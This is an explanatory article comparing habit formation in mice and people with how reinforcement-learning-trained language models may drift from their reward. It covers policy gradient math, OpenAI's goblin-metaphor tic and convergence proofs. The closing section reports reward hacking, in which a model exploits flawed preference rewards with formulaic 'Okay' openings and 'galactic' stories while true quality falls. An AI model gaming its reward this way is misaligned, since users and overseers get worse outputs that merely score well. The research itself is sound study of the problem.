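# Habits learned by repetition as an analogy for AI policies that drift from reward

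## What it means for learned behavior to track reward

In psychology, a habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers, whether or not the person or animal currently wants the result. In machine learning, reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a program by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring actions more likely. Developers typically use it late in building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Research on habits gives some reason to doubt that the finished system's behavior will follow the score, even though the score steers the training. On one account, a brain strengthens an action simply because the animal performed it, regardless of the outcome. If something similar happens in an artificial network, its behavior could also diverge from what the score rewards.

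Animals sometimes keep working for a reward they no longer want. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a sip of chocolate- or vanilla-flavored liquid food. After early training, a press produced food only after an unpredictable interval averaging 30 seconds. Some mice spent two days on this schedule and others seven. The experimenters then let each mouse drink its training flavor freely for 45 minutes and counted its presses over the next ten minutes, when no food was available. On a comparison day, the mouse filled up on the other flavor instead. The two-day mice pressed less after filling up on their training flavor than after filling up on the other one, while the seven-day mice pressed about as much on both days. In another test, food arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and any press restarted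 the wait. The seven-day mice kept pressing, got less food as a result, and were still pressing at high rates a day later.

In the AI case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage that personality scored replies with creature words above replies without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instruction, where that reward did not apply, as in samples with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which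 never had it, still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI calls this a "strange habit", but neither OpenAI nor Manusky and colleagues compare networks with animals. Anyone making that comparison has to be careful about what "reward" means for animals and for networks, and about whether the learner could have found out that the reward had changed.

### Reward, value and the tests for habit

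A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the network is the policy, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training programs instead treat a whole reply as one action.

Reward is a score for an action or its result, but it works differently in animal experiments and language model training. A mouse tastes its reward, and how much it values the taste depends on how much it has just drunk. A language model's reward is a number that the training program computes and uses to adjust the network, which need not receive that number as an input.

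Value is the total reward a learner can expect from some point onward. The reward prediction error (RPE) is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a mouse expects a drink with probability 0.7 and gets one, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 drinks. When rewards arrive over a sequence of steps, the error also includes the value of the new situation and becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the situations before and after the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Value-based learning changes behavior according to how good the outcome was, while value-free learning strengthens an action because the learner took it, whatever the outcome.

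Both ideas go back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under his law of effect, described in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), satisfaction after a response strengthens the link between the situation and that response, and discomfort weakens it. Under his law of exercise, the link grows with the number of times the animal has made the response in that situation, other things being equal. Thorndike thought an act repeated often enough could become more firmly tied to the situation than a rarer, more satisfying one, even if the frequent act brought the animal little or no satisfaction. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) express the law of exercise as a running average of past choices, and the law of effect as a running average in which each choice is also multiplied by +1 if it was rewarded or −1 if it was not.

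Psychologists use outcome devaluation to find out what keeps an action going. They make the reward worthless and see whether the trained action continues. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the classic version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenter separately pairs the pellets with a drug that causes sickness. The rat then gets the lever back, but no pellets come, so it must rely on what it already knows rather than learn from tasting them during the test. If the rat presses less, it was pressing for the sake of the pellet, and psychologists call the action goal-directed. If it keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse, they call the action a habit.

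Contingency degradation leaves the reward's value unchanged but makes the reward no longer depend on the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which the same food arrives whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that has learned that pressing produces food then presses less. The procedure used by Manusky and colleagues goes further, because each press restarts the clock and so postpones the food.

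Persistence in these tests is weaker evidence for value-free learning than it may seem. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that sensitivity to the tests confirms goal-directed control, but psychologists have no comparable established test that positively detects a habit. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, contrast habits as links between a cue and a response with habits as stored values, where the animal keeps a running estimate of how much reward an action has brought in the past and does not consult its present needs. An animal using stored values would also persist after devaluation, because its behavior would still depend on past reward. The results from the seven-day mice are consistent with both accounts.

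### How a language model learns

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) formally describes the stages in which developers typically build a language model. Two of these stages, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, don't use a reward. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters θ (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make each actual next token in a vast body of text more probable. It maximizes the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the same kind of sum over a smaller, curated set of prompts and good replies, but counts only the tokens of the reply. This is behavior cloning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded actions.

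Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning. The model writes replies, another network or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the model according to the scores. A scoring network has learned to predict human preferences. For scoring programs, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the examples of unit tests and exact-match checks. OpenAI states that its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The order of stages is not strict. In the goblin case, the fine-tuning data included replies from reinforcement learning, so the model was partly learning to imitate itself.

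The usual algorithms belong to the policy gradient family, and their basic step is short:

Δθ = α × A(s, a) × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient of its logarithm, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The advantage, A, is how much better the action's reward was than a baseline. The step size α is a small positive number. If an action the model has just sampled did better than the baseline, the update makes it more likely, in proportion to how much better it did. If the action did worse, A is negative and the update makes it less likely.

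Suppose the model writes four replies to one prompt, and two earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0. One common method, which Lambert describes, sets each reply's baseline to the average reward of the other three. A successful reply then has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and a failed one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3. If all four replies had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the network would not change.

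The rule follows from calculus. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each possible reply's probability times its reward, and only the probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of expected reward is therefore the average of (reward × gradient of log-probability) over replies drawn from the policy, so the training program can estimate it by sampling replies. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply from the reward leaves this average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

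Two features of the rule matter for the comparison with habit. First, the program scores only the actions the model samples, so a better action that the model never tries gets no credit. Second, a supervised fine-tuning step has the same form as the rule, but with the advantage fixed at 1, so it makes the recorded action more likely regardless of the outcome. This is mathematically close to the law of exercise, except that the model usually didn't produce the recorded action itself.

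### Four senses of reward tracking

"The behavior tracks the reward" can mean at least four things.

1. Reward sets the direction of each update during training.
2. Training ends near the policy that earns the most reward.
3. Behavior changes when the reward changes.
4. The agent pursues reward itself, choosing actions because they will earn it.

People easily confuse these, but none guarantees another. For example, suppose a warehouse robot can carry parcels down a left, middle or right corridor. A scoring program gives points for each delivery, the most for the right corridor and the fewest for the left, with a bonus for speed.

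Suppose we train the robot by policy gradient, starting from a policy that almost never leaves the left corridor. Every update comes from the points, and the robot gets steadily faster, but it stays in the worst corridor. Raising the points for the right corridor makes no difference, because the robot does not go there. The robot also drives without aiming at points, so its behavior tracks reward only in sense 1.

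The robot could instead learn without points, by copying recordings of an expert who speeds down the right corridor. Its score would end up close to the best possible, so its behavior would track reward in sense 2, even though no update used a score. If the owner then changed the scoring but kept training on the same recordings, the robot would keep driving the same way.

Sense 3 alone holds if a mediocre driver replaces the expert. This driver reads the current scoring sheet and switches from the left corridor to the middle one when the sheet changes, but always overlooks the right one. The owner makes new recordings after each change and retrains the robot on them. The robot's behavior shifts with the reward, but only because the driver's does, and it never gets near the best score.

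In the final case, the robot has a hand-written planner that searches for ways to get points and an out-of-date list of where points come from. It parks beside a scanner that once gave points for empty boxes and leaves the parcels where they are. This robot pursues reward (sense 4) but gets hardly any. Reward never shaped it, and its list isn't updated when the scoring rules change.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), uses a stricter version of sense 4. To count as a "reward optimizer", a system must get a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. The robot at the scanner would fail the first condition.

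Of the four senses, the policy gradient rule guarantees only sense 1, and only on average, since the update from a small sample of replies can point the wrong way. Sense 2 requires much more, above all enough exploration to find the better actions. Sense 3 has to be tested differently in animals and networks. Experimenters devalue a food and test the animal at once, without further training. The same test would be uninformative for a language model, because a change to the scoring rule can't affect the network while the training program is switched off. A fair test for a network is to continue training under the new reward and see how its behavior changes. Among the mouse experiments, the hour with the restarting clock is closer to this test, because the mice had real feedback from the new rule and could have learned from it.

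### Drift and badly chosen rewards

Drift from reward here means that behavior moves away from what the current reward favors, or fails to move toward it, for reasons other than the reward. A badly chosen reward is nearly the opposite problem, because behavior follows the signal but the signal is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example. A designer wants an agent to reach a goal and rewards it for hitting intermediate targets on the way. The agent learns to circle the goal, collecting reward indefinitely without ever reaching it. This behavior still tracks reward in senses 1 and 2, even though it isn't what the designer wanted.

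The two problems can look identical from outside. We can tell them apart by scoring the unwanted behavior and its alternatives with the reward actually in force. If the unwanted behavior scores higher, the reward is at fault; otherwise, something else is keeping the behavior going. The circling agent is an example of the first case. The seven-day mice under the restarting clock are an example of the second, since each press lost them food.

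The goblin case involves both a badly chosen reward and drift. Under the Nerdy instruction, creature words tended to score higher, so that part reflects a badly chosen reward. The Nerdy reward did not apply elsewhere, and OpenAI's explanation is that the tic transferred from one setting to the other and that fine-tuning on the model's own replies could then reinforce it. This part is drift, but not necessarily value-free drift, because a reward-driven update in one setting can change behavior in another that uses the same parameters. It is unclear from GPT-5.5 how much of the tic survives once the reward is gone, because the model's training began before OpenAI had found the cause and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins.

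Engineers also say "drift" when a policy moves away from an earlier version of itself. Many training programs limit this movement by penalizing the policy for differing from a frozen earlier version, called the reference policy. This KL penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty can cause drift from reward, because it keeps the policy near its old behavior even where the reward favors something new.

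### Four views

On the first view, repetition alone can build behavior. The best-known model of this is by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig. The University of Warwick's *Train the brain to form good habits through repetition* (2019) reports that, after long training, their simulated rodents stuck with a lever even when the reward had moved to the other one. The opposing view is that trained policies follow their reward, so odd behavior is usually a sign of an odd reward or unfinished training. Turner holds that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, accepting sense 1 but denying that sense 4 is the normal result. On the last view, past behavior acts as a prior, a starting distribution that reward adjusts but does not replace. Lambert similarly presents the core objective of training from human feedback as optimizing a reward with a penalty on distance from the starting distribution.

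Some of these views are compatible. For example, reward can direct every update while the starting point largely determines where training ends up. The views conflict over what happens to a model that trains on its own outputs, what training does when the reward is no better than chance, and how long an old behavior lasts after it stops being rewarded.

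## The case from brains that repetition builds behavior without value

In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig revive the old idea that a habit directly links a situation to an action. Leading models at the time relied on stored values instead. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues object that psychologists since Thorndike have also described habits as growing through repetition, whether or not a reward followed. If so, habits may form without reinforcement learning.

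### A habit rule with no reward in it

The 2019 model has three parts. A goal-directed controller chooses actions by the outcomes it predicts. A habit controller keeps a number, H, for the strength of each action in each situation. An arbiter sets how much weight each controller has in the final choice. After every choice, the habit controller updates its numbers:

H ← H + α(taken − H)

Here "taken" is 1 for the action the animal just took and 0 for all others, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in parentheses is the action prediction error (APE), the gap between what the animal did and how strongly the controller predicted it. The rule has no reward term.

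Suppose a rat can press a left or a right lever, each lever starts with a strength of H = 0.5, and α is 0.1. One press on the left lever raises its strength by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.55. The next press adds only 0.045, because the action is now slightly more predictable. After ten presses, the left lever's strength is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.83. If the rat then presses the right lever ten times, each press multiplies the left lever's strength by 0.9, bringing it to about 0.29. The numbers would be the same whether the left lever had delivered food every time or never.

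H is therefore a running average of recent choices, which is also how Lebedeva and colleagues expressed Thorndike's law of exercise. If the rat keeps choosing the left lever 80% of the time, H for that lever settles around 0.8, however much reward the lever gives. A stored value updated by the same kind of rule, but with the reward in place of "taken", would settle around the average reward.

This accounts for the results of the standard habit tests. Making the food worthless changes what the goal-directed controller predicts, but it doesn't change H. If the habit controller has most of the weight, the rat keeps pressing. The same goes for contingency degradation, where the food no longer depends on the press. The model also produces perseveration, the common tendency to repeat recent choices when an experiment repeatedly offers the same options.

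However, the researchers tested the model with a computer program, not on living animals. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports that they designed the program to behave like a living brain. The simulation shows that a rule without values can produce the behavior psychologists call habit. It can't show that brains use this rule, because stored values would explain the same behavior.

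The rule also has an important limit, which is easiest to see if the habit controller runs alone. Suppose it picks the left lever with probability H. From 0.5, H is equally likely to move up to 0.55 or down to 0.45, so its average change is zero. This is true at any value of H, because H rises by α(1 − H) with probability H and falls by αH with probability 1 − H. In a single simulation, though, a chance streak of left presses makes further left presses more likely, and H eventually approaches 0 or 1. Starting from 0.5, each outcome occurs in half of all simulations. Repetition alone therefore builds a stable routine, but which one is a matter of chance, so if only one lever gives a reward, half of these simulated rats will settle on the wrong lever.

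### A dopamine signal for actions

Six years after the model was published, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues reported evidence of an APE in mouse brains in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). Neuroscientists have long linked RPEs to dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release. The experiment compared dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions.

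Each trial began when a thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a half-second burst of overlapping tones. Mostly low tones (5–10 kHz) meant water at one side port, and mostly high tones (20–40 kHz) meant water at the other. A correct choice earned the mouse two microliters of water.

In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it did not, as a reward prediction error (RPE) would. In the tail of the striatum, at the rear, dopamine hardly responded to the outcome but rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

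A signal that accompanies movement isn't necessarily an action prediction error (APE), so the researchers checked whether the tail signal changed as the habit rule predicts. The error should shrink as the mouse's response to each sound becomes predictable, and the signal did fall over training. Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle did not explain the fall. The signal was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. It grew when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. Unexpectedly large drinks, missing drinks and a port that began to give three times as much water each altered the ventral signal but had no significant effect on the tail signal.

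To test whether the tail contributes to learning, Greenstreet and colleagues then destroyed it in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower peak performance. Removing only the dopamine neurons that supply the tail had a similar effect. In another group, the researchers infused the tail with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning. The drug impaired learning during training but did not affect mice that already knew the task, so it affected learning rather than the ability to perform the task.

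The most direct evidence comes from artificially releasing dopamine. After 150 ordinary trials, the experimenters began triggering dopamine release with pulses of light in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, whenever the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice developed a bias toward that opposite side. The light did not bias the choice on the trial when it came on, so the extra dopamine changed only later choices, as a teaching signal should. Triggering dopamine release in the ventral striatum at the same moment produced no such bias.

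Two control experiments make it less likely that the light felt good. Mice neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. In a free-choice task, ventral stimulation drew them toward the stimulated port, while tail stimulation did not. The tail signal seems to strengthen the link between a particular sound and an action, rather than make the action more attractive in general.

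Natural variation in dopamine fits this too. After a larger tail response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice, and their next path to the port looked more like the last one. These are correlations in four and six mice respectively, so they are weaker evidence than the stimulation result.

Other laboratories think tail dopamine encodes a threat prediction error, because they found that it responds to threats such as air puffs and loud sounds and rises when mice start to avoid something. Greenstreet and colleagues also found threat responses, in the same mice, when spots expanded on a screen overhead. But they report that their stimulation had no detectable aversive effect, even at higher power than they needed to shift choices. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, and cite genetic work that found threat-related and acceleration-related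 responses in different populations of cells reaching the tail. How the two signals work together is still an open question. The threat account is a good reason to doubt that the tail has only one function, but it doesn't readily explain why stimulation would make a mouse repeat a harmless response to a tone.

These experiments identify a signal that can strengthen actions regardless of reward. However, none of them made the water worthless to trained mice, so they also do not show that the resulting behavior would survive outcome devaluation.

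### What the two signals do together

Greenstreet and colleagues simulated the sound task with a value-based controller that learns from RPEs and a value-free controller that learns from APEs. The value-free controller could not learn the task alone because it began by choosing left and right at random and had only those random choices to repeat. The value-based controller could learn alone, but the two together learned faster. The value-free controller made no difference at first, but once the value-based controller had begun to favor the correct side for each sound, the APEs strengthened those choices.

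The simulation also showed how control could pass from the value-based controller to the value-free one without an arbiter. The researchers assumed that the value-based controller's links between sounds and actions decay over time when RPEs are small. Those links drove choices early in training. As they faded, the value-free controller took over, having by then stored the same responses.

The takeover depends on that assumed decay, but the mice showed a matching pattern. Briefly silencing the tail's output neurons had no significant effect on choices early in training. The effect grew consistently once the mice got more than 65% of trials right, and it was largest in experts. Shutting down the tail with a drug also impaired expert mice, but shutting down another part of the striatum did not.

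The habit rule based on tail dopamine strengthens the action taken and leaves the alternatives alone, because the researchers never saw tail dopamine dip at the time of an action. The 2019 rule also weakens the alternatives, and this difference could affect how long a habit lasts. The researchers report that it doesn't change the general properties of the algorithm, but it does change what happens to an abandoned action. In the lever example, ten left presses followed by ten right presses would leave both levers at 0.83. Under the 2019 rule, the left lever would fall to 0.29 while the right one rose to 0.71. Under the tail-dopamine rule, then, practicing a new action builds a competitor to the old habit without weakening it.

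### A slow process that treats errors like successes

The evidence from people comes from their mistakes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account ...*, analyzed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six datasets, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture from feedback that reliably marked each answer correct or incorrect. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared at least ten times.

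The number of pictures matters because working memory holds only a few items for a short time. Someone learning two pictures can remember the last correct key for each. Six pictures are too many for most people, so their choices should depend more on any slower form of learning.

Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people learned from their errors. Suppose someone has pressed one wrong key for a picture of a cow three times and the other wrong key once. A learner driven by RPEs will have lowered its estimate of the first key further, so its next mistake is more likely to be the other key. People avoided their earlier mistakes in this way when there were few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency seemed to vanish in four of the five datasets with blocks of that size. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in large blocks were more likely to be ones they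 had made often before.

Models that combined working memory with reward learning did not reproduce this. They predicted that people would keep avoiding their frequent mistakes even in large blocks. Making the slow process ignore negative feedback was not enough, because working memory still steered the simulated people away from some errors. The slow process had to counteract that steering, which it did in the best-fitting model by moving the strength of the chosen key toward 1 after every answer, right or wrong. Collins also tried adding policy compression, in which people save effort by favoring keys that work for many pictures, but those variants did not reproduce the errors either.

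Feedback was less reliable in the seventh dataset, where the correct key earned positive feedback 92% of the time in some blocks and 77% in others. This gave the 34 participants a reason to average the feedback over many trials. The best model again paired an outcome-sensitive working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key the person had pressed.

Such a process is useless for learning on its own. Collins simulated a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities, and the slow process performed at chance however large the difference between them. She then added a crude working memory that stored only the last result from each option. When the memory and the slow process had equal weight, the slow process came to prefer the better option, and its preference grew with how often that option was rewarded, much as a reward learner's would. This happened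 because working memory led to the better option being chosen more often, and the slow process strengthened whichever option was chosen more.

This makes repetition easy to mistake for reward learning. In most experiments with two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so researchers can't compare different mistakes. A person whose slow learning only tracks past choices will seem to be learning the options' values.

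Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out reward learning. A model with all three processes (working memory, repetition and reward learning) fit less well after allowing for its extra complexity, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. So reward learning might be present but contribute little in this task, and other experiments might show its effect. A form of reward learning she did not test might also explain the errors. She thinks it unlikely that the reliable feedback switched reward learning off, because researchers generally think it works without deliberate control.

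The slow process in her best-fitting models may not be entirely value-free either. Right and wrong answers both strengthen the chosen key, but the models allow the increase to be smaller after a wrong answer. If the increases do differ, feedback gives correct keys a small advantage even without working memory. The simulation in which the slow process performed at chance used equal increases.

### Repetition with value held fixed

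A more direct test is to vary how often people choose something while keeping its value fixed. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), a registered report, which means they committed to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Participants came to the lab on five days and repeatedly chose between two shapes, each worth a fixed number of points.

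Some shapes were worth the same but were usually paired with different alternatives. For example, one five-point shape usually appeared beside a three-point shape, so participants tended to choose it. Another usually appeared beside a seven-point shape, so they tended to reject it. After each choice, the screen showed the points for both shapes, so participants could also learn the value of the one they had rejected. On the last day, shapes of equal value appeared together for the first time.

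Among the 213 participants in this analysis, past choices influenced new ones, but much less than value did. A one-standard-deviation difference in how often participants had chosen the shapes multiplied the odds of choosing the one they had chosen more often by about 1.25 (coefficient 0.222). A one-standard-deviation difference in points multiplied the odds of choosing the better shape by about 9.6 (coefficient 2.258). Participants were also quicker to choose the shapes they had chosen more often.

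In a second task, participants earned no points. They followed computer instructions to select one of two figures, one in 80% of trials and the other in 20%. Later, when they could choose freely, participants slightly preferred the figures they had selected more often. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and response times showed no matching effect. Nebe and colleagues also point out that following an instruction may itself feel rewarding, so removing the points may not have removed all reward.

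Selecting a shape or figure more often did not make participants like it more in either task. This fits the value-free account because it suggests that repetition changed their choices without making the options seem more valuable.

The results from the computational models were less consistent. The preregistered comparison favored a model with reward learning alone. An exploratory comparison then added a model in which giving more weight to repetition meant giving less to reward, and it strongly favored this new model for 211 of the 213 participants. A modest change in how the two processes combined thus reversed the conclusion. This is a reason for some caution about Collins's result too, although her case also rests on a pattern of errors that the rival models did not reproduce.

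Nebe and colleagues also tested whether different measures of habit capture the same thing. They compared six tasks, including versions of outcome devaluation and contingency degradation. If a single process produced habits in all six, people with strong habits in one task should tend to have strong habits in the others. The researchers were looking for correlations of at least 0.5, but the largest was −0.09 between choice measures and 0.20 between response-time measures. None of the tasks correlated in the expected way with questionnaires about everyday habits.

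The researchers did not measure how reliable each task was, and unreliable measures would correlate weakly even if they shared a cause. Still, the result makes it risky to generalize from one kind of habit to another. It does not challenge the finding that repetition affects later choices, but it weakens the assumption that repetition causes every action that persists after devaluation. The mice that kept pressing for a food they had just filled up on might have done so because of something other than repetition.

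### Values that people learn against their interests

Collins's model implies that outcomes affect people's choices mainly through working memory. If so, people should be able to ignore a reward they know is uninformative. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) found in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* that people often can't.

In the first experiment, 504 participants chose between two colored shapes to try to win a gold coin. The chance of winning depended on the color. The computer randomized the shapes' positions, and the instructions stated that position did not matter. For half of the participants, a story about a wizard buying leaves blown about by the wind explained why. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

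The researchers looked at trials in which both colors differed from those on the previous trial, so the last outcome carried no information about the current options. Participants who had the story chose the same side again 47% of the time after a win and 44% of the time after a loss. Without the story, the figures were 48% and 43%. The habit rule cannot produce the difference between wins and losses, because participants had chosen the side once in either case and only the outcome differed. Overall, participants switched sides slightly more often than they stayed.

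The effect was small but persistent. In a second experiment, 158 people did the task on three consecutive days, and the effect was larger on the third day than on the first. It was also larger when position determined the reward and color was irrelevant. In that version, participants repeated a color 61% of the time after a win and 47% after a loss. Those who relied more on the irrelevant feature made worse choices and earned smaller bonuses.

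This weakens any claim that automatic learning in people is always value-free, but it less clearly contradicts Collins. The influence of a past reward faded within about three trials, which looks more like her fast, forgetful process than her slow one. But participants with less working memory capacity showed more of the irrelevant learning, which would be odd if working memory produced it. The simplest reading is that people have some automatic value learning as well as a tendency to repeat past actions, just as Greenstreet and colleagues found separate dopamine signals for reward and action in mice.

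### Repetition needs something else to choose

The repetition system copies actions that something else has selected. In the simulated mice, the value-based controller selected them, and in Collins's model, working memory did. In the unrewarded task by Nebe and colleagues, the experimenters' instructions determined which figure participants would select most often. When nothing else guides the choices, as in the lever example, the agent can still form a firm habit, but one unrelated to reward.

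A habit can therefore reflect reward without reward ever having strengthened it directly. Greenstreet and colleagues make this point about the tail of the striatum. Its links between sounds and actions form by repetition, but the mice first took those actions to get water, so the links record which actions have brought reward over the long run. This record is useful while the world stays the same, because a few unlucky trials won't disturb it. It also preserves any mistake made often enough by the system that first chose the actions.

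None of these researchers applies the finding to trained AI systems. The closest equivalent in a neural network would be a training step that makes an output more likely because the network produced it, regardless of its score. An ordinary policy gradient step does not do this, since it makes outputs that score below the baseline less likely. Training a model on its own unfiltered outputs comes close, and the result should depend heavily on whatever shaped those outputs.

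## The case that trained policies follow their reward

Unlike the habit rule, a policy gradient step makes actions that score below the baseline less likely. On this view, that difference is decisive, because when reward enters every update, enough training removes the effect of lucky streaks and the policy settles on the behavior with the highest reward.

### How the baseline turns success into failure

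The simplest case is a policy with a few actions, one situation and one adjustable number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for each logit:

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

Here π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The difference in parentheses makes actions with above-average reward more likely and actions with below-average reward less likely.

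Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 and has probability 0.9, while action B gives a reward of 1 and has probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.55, so B's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 per unit step, and A's falls by the same amount. A becomes less likely even though the policy chooses it nine times as often as B and its reward is always positive. The habit rule, applied alone to the same choices, would on average leave both probabilities unchanged.

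Real training usually has to estimate this gradient from sampled actions, and the baseline then affects each update. The table shows how much one sampled action changes B's logit, again per unit step.

| Sampled action | How often | Change with no baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pays 0.5) | 90% | −0.05 | +0.005 |
| B (pays 1) | 10% | +0.9 | +0.405 |
| Average | | +0.045 | +0.045 |

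Without a baseline, nine in ten updates strengthen A because the policy chose it and received some reward. Individually, these updates look like habit formation, and only the rare, large updates from B reverse them. When the baseline is subtracted, A's reward of 0.5 becomes negative, so every update favors B.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, uses the average reward of a group of replies as the baseline. A negative update therefore means that a reply scored below that average, not necessarily that it was bad. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that when replies earn graded scores, a wrong reply can have a positive advantage if the rest of its group scored even lower.

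### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Mei and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy. After t steps, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, and the proof shows that c is also above zero.

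The theorem's first condition is that every action in every situation has its own logit. The program must also compute the gradient from the true rewards of all actions instead of estimating it from samples. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is fixed at 2/5 in the one-situation case. With many situations, the step size must be smaller and training must have some chance of starting in each of them. A neural network fails the first condition because it uses the same parameters across situations, so the theorem describes an idealized learner rather than a language model.

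Later work removed the need for exact gradients, at least when there is only one situation. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that training with gradients estimated from samples also converges to the best action, given a suitable constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

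Neither paper discusses habits, but their proofs also explain why a policy gradient learner doesn't stay on the wrong lever forever, whereas half of the simulated rats would. Under the 2019 habit rule, the chance of trying an unused lever shrinks so quickly that the rat may never press it again. Under softmax policy gradient, the more probable an action is, the less sampling it again changes its logit. Mei and colleagues showed in 2024 that an action's probability can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the policy is certain to try every action again eventually.

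The policy can take a long time to favor B if it rarely chooses B at first. If B starts at probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the push on its logit is 0.001 × 0.4995, or about 0.0005, roughly 90 times weaker. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, B takes 14 steps to go from 0.1 to 0.5, but about 1,000 steps from 0.001. The reward still determines the direction, but the speed depends on how often the policy already chooses B, which in turn depends on everything that shaped the policy before.

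With three actions, the probability of the best one can even fall at first. In the 2020 paper, the actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy took more than 7,000 steps just to leave the neighborhood of the second-best action. That action's reward was almost as high as the best one's and it started out five times as likely, so the initial update toward it was more than four times as large.

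Convergence can take far longer when a task involves long sequences of decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which these methods need an astronomical number of steps, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. A guarantee about the policy that training eventually reaches may therefore be little help in predicting the behavior of a model whose developers stop after a few hundred updates.

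### Policies that exploit a flawed reward

If behavior follows reward, it should follow a bad reward even when the results get worse. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by training a Qwen language model for 200 steps either to reply to counseling patients or to write short stories. The reward came from networks trained on psychologists' preferences for counseling and readers' preferences for stories. The researchers estimated true quality with separate benchmarks.

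The reward rose throughout training, but quality improved and then declined. The counseling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story benchmark score from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers then changed the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of replies and could describe a bad pattern that the reward network seemed to score highly. A third model checked new replies for these patterns, and each match subtracted 0.5 points from the reply's reward. "Okay" spread as before until a penalty covered it. Several other common patterns became much rarer after their penalties began, although some persisted at low rates to the end. This is better evidence than the rising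 score alone, because the researchers changed the reward and behavior changed in the expected direction.

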